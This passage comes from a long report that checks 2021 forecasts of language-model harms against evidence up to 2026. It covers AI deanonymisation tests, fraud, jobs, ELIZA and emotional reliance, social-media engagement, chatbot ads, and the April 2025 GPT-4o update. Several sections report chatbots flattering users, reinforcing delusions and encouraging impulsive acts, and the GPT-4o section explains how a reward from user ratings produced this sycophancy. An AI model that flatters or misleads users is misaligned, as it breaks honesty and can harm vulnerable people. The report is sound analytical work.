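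*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) also tested some defences. A language model wrote 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person, and other models tried to name the interviewee. The five best set-ups were right 47% to 48% of the time. Hiding the names of people, places and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews that models had solved, at least one model could still name the interviewee in 85.3% of cases after those names were hidden.

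Telling the models to respect privacy cut their accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but this protected privacy less than the drop suggests. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its searches, so anyone able to read the search results would have had it too.

Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews about people's use of AI and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), with no list of true names to check them against. The artificial interviews were easier to match, partly because every subject had put personal information online. The 3.4% figure may be a better guide to the risk for an ordinary person, though it will probably rise as the tools improve.

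These tests all measure what AI can do and don't record harm to anyone. A job applicant would be unlikely to learn that an employer had inferred her religion from old forum posts and rejected her for it. AI now has the ability that the 2021 projection required, but how often people use it to do harm is still unknown.

### Fraud

The precedent for fraud was the mass email scam. Weidinger and colleagues were mainly worried that a language model would make these scams more effective, by writing personal and convincing messages and by continuing the conversation when a victim replied, which at the time usually required a human. They noted that a model would not save criminals much money, because scam emails were already cheap to send. A model trained on someone's old messages could also impersonate that person to a relative or colleague.

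AI fraud did become common. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, and placed 15% under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents and found that impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 cases. Some of the impersonators, though, wanted to embarrass their target rather than steal money.

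Most of the recorded impersonations used faked faces and voices. Several companies lost money to criminals who posed as company executives. The DeepMind team correctly predicted fraud by impersonation, but they expected criminals to imitate people in writing. Email scams are profitable because sending millions of messages costs almost nothing, while a fake executive only has to fool one employee who can transfer money.

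Text written by language models may still account for more fraud than has been recorded. An executive can confirm that he never made a particular video call, but someone who receives a well-written scam email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Even if criminals use language models to write most of their scam emails, few of those cases will enter a database of AI incidents.

### Surveillance and censorship

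Mass surveillance once required millions of analysts to read what people had written. By 2021, a language model could learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, and social networks were using such models to find hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that a government could use similar tools to find political dissent. People who expect to be watched may also censor themselves, so the harm could extend well beyond the people the government identifies.

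This is one of the closest of the ten analogies. Finding hate speech and finding criticism of a government are the same technical task with different examples, so there was little reason to doubt that a method for the first would work for the second. As with recommender systems and chatbots, it was uncertain how organisations would choose to use it.

Incident records are little help in finding out about surveillance and censorship. Li and colleagues identified 41 kinds of harm in their 499 cases, and neither was among them. But security services do not report their activities to public databases, and a person under surveillance may never know about it. The experiments on anonymous writers are more informative. They show that a government could identify a critic for only a few dollars, though not that any government has done so.

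### Jobs

Weidinger and colleagues based their predictions about work on early studies of AI and industrial robots. These studies suggested that some people would lose their jobs but that widespread unemployment was unlikely in the short to medium term. Effects could differ between occupations. For example, US government forecasters expected the number of customer-service workers to fall by 2029, but expected demand for translators to grow quickly despite better translation software.

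The team was more worried about the jobs that would remain. Automation might create a few well-paid jobs in developing the technology and many badly paid ones in checking its output. In factories and warehouses, robots had removed some dangers and dull tasks, but some people had to work faster, with less freedom and less contact with colleagues. Customer-service staff who worked alongside language models might have the same experience.

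By 2026, economists could check the prediction about employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

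Both results fit the expectation of some displacement without mass unemployment. The comparison with robots did not suggest that young people would be affected first. One explanation is that an employer who needs fewer workers can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone. Hiring would then fall before headcount, which would fit the French figures. But a gap between the jobs most exposed to AI and other jobs does not by itself prove that AI caused it, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

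The employment forecast has therefore been reasonably accurate so far. The projection as a whole cannot yet be judged, because the main worry in 2021 was about inequality and the quality of work, and hiring figures don't measure whether people with jobs must now work faster or with less freedom.

### Creative work

Weidinger and colleagues based their projection about creative work on patent-busting, in which a drug company makes a compound that works like a patented medicine but is different enough not to infringe the patent. Similarly, a language model might produce work that is different enough from a writer's or musician's original not to infringe copyright but similar enough to replace it. People had already used GPT-2, an early language model, to write stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett. The team also noted that patent-busting can benefit the public by making medicines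 more widely available, and that imitations of creative work might have similar benefits.

Li and colleagues counted 69 incidents in which people lost control of copyright, other intellectual property or their own likeness. Most such complaints are about violated rights, whereas the 2021 projection was about work that infringes on nobody's rights. Some other incidents were closer, including controversies over organisations that used AI output instead of work by human artists.

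Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors closed the online submission portals. The stories harmed other writers by making it harder for editors to find good work. The comparison with medicines would not have predicted this harm, because a copied medicine takes sales from the original by working equally well.

Cases like these show that some of the expected harm has occurred, but not that creative work in general has become less profitable, which was the larger fear. Li and colleagues point out that such a loss can take months or years to measure. "Occurred on a smaller scale" is the best grade for now, but it could change once there are good figures on artists' incomes.

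### What the list left out

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately excluded harms from training the models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. They also excluded dangers that depended on abilities several years away, and systems that combine language with images or other media.

The last of these exclusions mattered a great deal. Of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied, 219 involved systems that produce text, and the other 280 involved images, video, audio or a mixture. Malicious use was the most common type of failure for all of these other systems, while text systems often caused harm by inventing facts. The list of 21 risks includes nothing like sexualised fakes of real people, although 46 of the 499 incidents involved sexualisation.

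It would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction, since the team said such systems needed separate assessment. The team also thought several of its conclusions would apply to these systems, and fraud is a good example. But a company that used the list to prepare would have concentrated on text and been less ready for faked voices and faces.

The flood of magazine submissions is a clearer omission because it involves text, which the list was meant to cover. Li and colleagues found no earlier classification that included this harm. The DeepMind team described a similar case, in which bots overwhelmed a US government consultation in 2017, but treated it as a form of disinformation. AI-written stories can overwhelm editors even when the people who send them do not intend to deceive anyone.

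Leaving out distant capabilities weakened the list less. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reports from the AI Incident Database and concluded that harm had so far correlated only weakly with a system's capability. Many incidents involved fairly simple, single-purpose systems. This pattern may not hold for more capable models.

### Comparing risk lists with recorded incidents

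To see what the developers of AI models worry about, Rao and colleagues collected nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the standard template unfilled. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of 2,863 distinct risks. Rao and colleagues compared these mentions with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with the 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

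| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic output (44%) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). These made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. These may also have been the problems they could most easily see while testing a model.

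Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap for malicious use is too large to dismiss among developers, but it is only five percentage points among researchers, and part of that may come from the sorting method. The team used GPT-4o to sort the incidents into categories. When they tested it on risks that people had already sorted, it matched the human label 83% of the time, and its most common mistake was to label a risk as malicious use when people had put it in another category.

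The percentages also measure different things. A framework may list a danger once whether it threatens ten people or ten million, and each further framework that includes the danger adds to the count. The share of incidents depends on what journalists cover and volunteers submit. Researchers who devote 18% of their lists to economic, social and environmental harm are not predicting that it will make up 18% of incidents.

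Incident databases are especially bad at recording slow harms. Li and colleagues took their cases from the AI Incident Database and from AIAAIC, the record that RiskLens searches. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden, so a gradual fall in hiring doesn't qualify. Job loss appears only once among the 499 incidents, yet Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found an employment gap affecting young workers across the jobs most exposed to AI.

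Publicity distorts the counts too. A deepfake of a politician is easy to understand and makes a good news story, so it is likely to enter a database. Companies have little reason to publish the faults they find while testing their own products. Employees and students who use AI against the rules usually try to hide it.

Sorting the reports also requires difficult judgements. When a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed that it had. In one case a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they classified the case as if the decision had been wrong. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of such judgements, in which two experts read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of the harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

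Rao and colleagues describe researchers' attention to economic and social harm as forward-looking, because such harm takes longer to appear and journalists are less likely to report it. They may be right, but a low count of incidents is not evidence that they are. Projections about slow harms need a different kind of test. For example, a yearly survey of writers' earnings would show more about the threat to creative work than incident reports would.

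## From ELIZA to emotional reliance on chatbots

Of the ten harms that DeepMind's researchers anticipated, over-trust in human-like systems has the oldest precedent. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient do most of the talking.

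ELIZA did not understand what people typed. It searched each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. Weizenbaum (1966) compared this to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only the first two words. The foreigner can still seem sympathetic by asking how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant of the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The patient therefore supplies most of the conversation's meaning and comes away feeling understood.

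ELIZA had this effect even on people who knew how simple the program was. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for a long time before she asked to try it. She knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum drew darker conclusions in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about ELIZA's legacy, recounts that he was startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He wrote that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", meaning that they credited the program with understanding it did not have, not that they became psychotic. Other writers later called this the ELIZA effect.

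Weizenbaum also disagreed with people who wanted to use such programs. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had once collaborated with him, hoped to treat patients with them. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month at best. Colby argued that an artificial therapist available at any time would be better. In 1967 Weizenbaum replied only that technical problems would delay such treatment for a very long time. By 1976 he objected on principle. He accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct psychiatric judgements, but held that they "ought not be given such tasks".

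### Are people polite to computers?

Weizenbaum's evidence consisted mostly of anecdotes. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University used experiments to support a much broader claim, that everyone automatically treats computers as social beings. Researchers call this theory "computers are social actors". *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of online health programs, lists some of the findings behind it. People preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team than with one on the other.

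The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion directly, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way.

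Reeves and Nass attributed this to evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so people's brains respond automatically to anything that behaves similarly. On this account, a few decades of experience with computers should not change this response.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script closely. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a machine only while it is new to them. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and emails on them, so a computer that taught people and praised itself was a novelty.

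The result has other possible explanations. Heyselaar points out that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite to both. The original study also had only ten people in each group, so its result could have been a fluke.

The replication gives reason not to assume that people will respond socially to every machine. But its relevance to chatbots is limited, because the experimenters deliberately made the computer impersonal. It had no voice or face, and it called itself "this computer" instead of "I". *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* explains that, in current versions of the theory, people treat a machine as more than a channel for information only if it gives enough social cues. Chatbots give many more of these cues than the desktop computer did.

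If people become attached to chatbots mainly because chatbots are new, the attachment should fade as they get used to them. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people talked repeatedly to a chatbot "friend" and rated it less likeable and less intimate each time. But attachment could persist or grow as chatbots improve if it depends mainly on how human-like they are.

People can also be polite to a machine without depending on it. The experiments made it more plausible that people would respond socially to chatbots, but they did not show that anyone would be harmed.

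### What researchers expected before ChatGPT

Two groups applied this history to modern chatbots in 2021. One, Weidinger and colleagues, stressed that users may know a chatbot is a machine and still respond to it socially, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. They might then assume that it has empathy or a stable identity, and rely on it for help that it can't safely give. In one invented example, an anxious user says that she needs therapy or a friend, and the chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist.

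The DeepMind team also expected people to tell chatbots their secrets. Some users might trust a human-like chatbot as they would a person, while others might confide in it because it is not a person and so cannot judge them. The team quoted the founder of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot company, who said that removing the human removes the stigma.

Attachment got less attention. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned companionship products and said some could be addictive, but did not examine how months of conversation with a chatbot might affect someone.

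A few months earlier, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, had named one of their three main dangers after Weizenbaum's program. In the "Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", a chatbot agrees with, or responds badly to, harmful content that the user introduced. Their example was Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that went along with a user's sexist remark. A reply such as "I agree with you!" can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what came before it.

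Chatbots could also give bad advice when a user's safety was at stake. In an earlier test, a person asked Apple's voice assistant Siri how many drinks were safe with a strong painkiller. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person took this to mean that drinking was safe until then. Dinan and colleagues warned that people in crisis would ask chatbots for help, and that a poor answer could be life-threatening.

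Later writers made the connection with mental health more explicit. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) applied the ELIZA effect to chatbots that agree with users who hint at self-harm. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), people who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development feared unhealthy attachment to chatbots. One mentioned a man in Belgium who died by suicide, possibly with a chatbot's encouragement. Such harms may already have begun by then, so these warnings are weaker evidence of foresight than those from 2021.

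### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

The most careful test so far of how chatbots affect loneliness is a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups.

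Before and after the trial, participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. On average they became slightly less lonely, but also socialised slightly less. Both changes were tiny, and because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, they could have come from something else, such as the holidays or the time of year.

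Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after accounting for their scores at the start of the trial. The trial can't show whether long conversations caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

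The comparison between text and voice is better evidence because the researchers assigned participants to one or the other. At the same amount of daily use, participants who used voice fared slightly better than those who used text, the opposite of what would be expected if more human-like chatbots were more harmful.

| Version of ChatGPT | Average minutes a day | Loneliness compared with text | Emotional dependence compared with text |
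|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The last two columns give regression coefficients, where negative numbers mean people were less lonely or less dependent. The advantage faded among people who used the voices for longer. Heavy users of the neutral voice had more problems than heavy users of text, such as spending less time with other people.

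People also disclosed more about themselves in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, and that users of a text chatbot can imagine any voice or personality they like. That would fit ELIZA, whose users typed at a terminal and imagined most of the understanding they saw in it.

Unexpectedly, people assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, also ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics, so confiding in a chatbot and depending on it do not always go together.

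The trial provides little evidence about extreme use. The average participant talked to ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Most participants showed little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. A four-week trial could easily miss a serious harm that affects a few people after months of long conversations.

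### Help for people who have nobody to talk to

Colby's argument for artificial therapists has become stronger since the 1960s, because chatbots have improved and many people still cannot get treatment. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, cite an estimate that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment. They also cite evidence that older, rule-based chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy improve patients' symptoms, although users find them rigid. Fang and colleagues mention earlier studies in which even short periods of chatbot use reduced loneliness.

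Volpato and colleagues followed 24 people who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared some of their conversations and gave interviews. All 24 valued the convenience, including quick replies when no person was available. Most also said they got useful advice, felt good and worried less about privacy or embarrassment than with other people.

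The participants had chosen to keep using chatbots, so anyone who had found one useless or upsetting was unlikely to take part. The study also excluded people on medication for their mental health. It shows that some users feel helped, but not how many are helped or whether they would have done better with another kind of support.

The researchers noticed that the chatbots' personal, positive and persuasive language in the conversations seemed to build trust but also to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine. Weizenbaum had worried about the same thing, though his program could produce only a crude version of that language.

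### Delusions, crises and deaths

Some users report a more serious harm, that a chatbot strengthens a person's false beliefs. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One user described a friend with existing mental-health problems who developed psychosis over several months of using ChatGPT. The friend shared long AI-written texts about alternate realities and said someone they both knew was a prophet.

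Milder cases may be easier to overlook. Another user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it confirmed all of the user's suspicions and praised their bravery. The user later realised that the conflict was largely imaginary and that following the advice would have caused a real one.

About 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions and 1.4% addiction. Noshin and Sultana estimated these shares by counting keywords, and they had searched for posts about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth. The figures therefore do not measure how common either problem is among ChatGPT users. Many of the stories were also second-hand, and nobody had checked the diagnoses.

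In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure corresponds to roughly 560,000 people and the other two to roughly 1.2 million each.

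These numbers measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. People who are already psychotic or suicidal also use chatbots, and some may find help there. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates could change as its methods improve. Researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it to tell whether it causes psychosis.

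Several families have blamed chatbots for deaths. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google later that year, alleging that the chatbot had made him dependent on it and had responded badly when he talked about suicide. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no trial established what part the chatbots had played.

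In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old California boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Other families sued the company that November.

Such claims are easy to repeat as if they had been proved. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) opens by stating as fact that a chatbot had "cultivated dependency" in the Florida boy, but later states, more accurately, that companion chatbots "have been alleged" to do this. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died, but not, by themselves, whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had written something else. A settlement doesn't establish this either.

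### How much ELIZA predicted

As projected, people were ready to confide in chatbots and to trust them while knowing they were machines. The analogy with ELIZA held, even though its code has almost nothing in common with a language model, because the shared cause is a human tendency to find understanding in fluent replies. The forecast depended mainly on how people respond to conversation, which had changed much less since 1966 than computers had, whereas a forecast based on recommender systems depended on what companies would choose to do.

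Emotional dependence on chatbots has been less common than Weizenbaum's phrase "quite normal people" suggests. Most participants in the trial showed little of it, and OpenAI saw signs of heightened attachment in only a small share of users. It is not yet clear whether chatbots make people lonelier.

Few people foresaw that chatbots would reinforce users' delusions. Dinan and colleagues came closest when they warned about uncritical agreement, but they were thinking mainly of agreement with offensive remarks. ELIZA could repeat a user's strange belief as a question, but it could not invent new evidence for the belief or write pages of theory about it. A modern chatbot can do both, and can continue for months, whereas Weizenbaum was struck by the effect of very short conversations.

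He also had no experience of chatbot use on anything like today's scale. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI alone. In a survey cited by Williams and Scurrell, 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, and 6% of those users spent more time with companions than with friends. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, even a very rare harm can affect many of them.

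A sceptic could object that this gives ELIZA too much credit, because "people will become emotionally involved with talking machines" is so vague that almost any outcome would fit it. This is a largely fair criticism of Weizenbaum's own warning. He did not say how many people would be affected, how badly or when, and he was arguing about what computers should do as much as predicting what they would do.

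The objection is much weaker against the 2021 texts, which described particular situations, such as a user in crisis asking a chatbot for help or a chatbot agreeing with something it should challenge. Researchers could look for these situations and might not have found them. People could have treated chatbots like search boxes, typing in questions without sharing their feelings.

Some of the ideas drawn from this history were also precise enough for evidence to count against them. Reeves and Nass claimed that people respond socially to all computers regardless of experience, but Heyselaar's participants did not. The results of the MIT and OpenAI trial went against the idea that a more human-like chatbot creates more dependence, at least for voices. A company that relied on this idea might have replaced its warm voice with a neutral one to protect its users, but the heaviest users of the neutral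 voice socialised less than heavy users of plain text.

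## From social media feeds to chatbots that flatter

ELIZA drew people in although Weizenbaum had not designed it to. Social media companies have worked for years to hold people's attention, and critics of AI often warn that chatbot companies will do the same.

### How a feed is optimised

A social media feed is a recommender system. When someone opens the app, the software gathers posts it could show, predicts how the person will react to each one, and puts those with the highest scores at the top. A simple scoring rule looks like this:

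score = (a × chance of a like) + (b × chance of a comment) + (c × expected viewing time)

The company chooses the weights a, b and c. Suppose a like counts for 1, a comment for 5 and viewing time for 0. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.25. A post likely to make the person angry, with a 2% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a comment, scores 0.52 and appears first. The person may later regret seeing it, but the formula doesn't include regret. If the person writes an angry comment, the software learns from it and gets better at finding posts that provoke such comments.

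Clicks and viewing time record impulses as well as considered choices, so they can be poor guides to what people would want on reflection. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by paying some Americans to use their phones less and letting others set limits on their own app use. They estimated from the results that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Companies could ask users whether their time was well spent, but most social media is free and funded by advertising, and longer visits let companies show more ads.

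### How well established the harm is

There is fairly good evidence that people use social media more than they would like, but researchers disagree much more about whether it damages young people's mental health. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That link is weak, and it doesn't show which causes the other. But a weak average link could still hide serious harm to a minority.

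Experiments can test whether social media causes harm, though most have involved adults. When researchers paid Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, their well-being improved slightly. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research on adolescents did not show that social media changes their health across the population. The committee did not rule out harm to particular teenagers.

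American juries also considered the question in 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the first such trial, in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and a distorted view of her body. US law protects companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers challenged the design of the apps instead, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters.

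Meta and Google replied that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that Kaley's therapist had never listed social media as a factor. The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not the sole cause. It found both companies liable. One juror said afterwards that they had wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta has since appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

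Meta also lost in New Mexico, where a jury found in March that the company had misled consumers about safety and awarded the state $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million after finding that Meta had created a public nuisance, according to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). The jury trial was mainly about child predators, so it is weaker evidence about addictive design.

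The settlement in The Star's headline ended a federal trial in a case brought by several states. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) puts the total at up to $18 billion, 30% of which depends on whether YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. Meta agreed to limit young users to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, to stop push notifications during school hours, and to restrict displays of "like" counts.

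Other cases ended without a verdict. Daily Journal reports that one plaintiff dropped his claim against Meta just before jury selection and received nothing from the company, though he had settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two more plaintiffs in November, during jury selection.

The trials revealed useful evidence about what companies intended. According to Michigan Public, jurors in Los Angeles saw a Meta document about the need to attract children before their teens to "win big" with teenagers. But a verdict about one woman can't show how many teenagers social media has harmed, and companies settle lawsuits for many reasons. So the link between social media and harm, on which the comparison with AI depends, is strong for compulsive use and uncertain for mental illness.

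### Five warnings from social media

In March 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, which named five attributes of social media that had harmed society and that AI shared. They thought the danger came from how companies would use these attributes rather than from the attributes themselves, and argued that governments still had time to step in.

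| Attribute | What Schneier and Sanders expected | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Ads inside conversations that users cannot tell from honest answers | Occurred on a smaller scale |
| Surveillance | Companies using what people tell a chatbot to target them | Occurred on a smaller scale |
| Virality | AI producing endless falsehoods and fake people, some of which spread widely | Cannot yet be judged |
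| Lock-in | Users staying because an assistant knows them or feels like a friend | Cannot yet be judged |
| Monopolisation | A few companies dominating the market and then exploiting their users | Cannot yet be judged |

The forecast about advertising was the most specific, and much of it came true within two years. Schneier and Sanders wrote that AI companies would be "pressured to embed ads in conversations". OpenAI began doing so on 9 February 2026 for American adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. After late November's online sales, ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*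 (2026). That figure extrapolates from a busy shopping period, so it may overstate a full year's revenue.

Schneier and Sanders feared most that a chatbot would recommend a product because its maker had paid. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to label ads clearly and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. The software that picks the ads runs separately from the software that writes the replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That description comes from OpenAI itself, but nobody has documented paid recommendations disguised as answers in ChatGPT. Among OpenAI's main rivals in February 2026, Anthropic was using its refusal to run ads as a selling point, and Google was keeping ads out of its Gemini assistant, though not out of its AI search summaries, according to Search Engine Journal.

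Conversations still feed into the advertising system despite the separation. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) writes that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of a conversation and uses this to help choose an ad. Schneier and Sanders expected something close to this when they imagined companies targeting people by their past chats. However, OpenAI says that it never sells conversations to advertisers and that users can turn personalisation off. By contrast, Schneier and Sanders cite an analysis of Facebook which found that more than 2,200 companies had passed on information about each user.

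Evidence on the other three attributes is thinner. AI-made fakes spread on social networks, but it isn't clear how much further they spread than the falsehoods people were already producing. Lock-in may be weaker than on social media because chatbot users can leave without persuading their friends to move too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports that some ChatGPT users checked its answers by asking Claude or Gemini the same question, which suggests they didn't feel trapped. An assistant that has stored years of information about a user's life could be much harder to give up.

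OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. An audience that size does not by itself make OpenAI a monopoly, and people who dislike ads can still choose a competitor that does not run them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of the five warnings mentions flattery, which became the best-documented way that chatbots gave people what they liked at the expense of what was good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, caused the chatbot to flatter users.

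OpenAI updates a model in two main steps. It first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

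In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

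The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The company judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

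OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company, as well as flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

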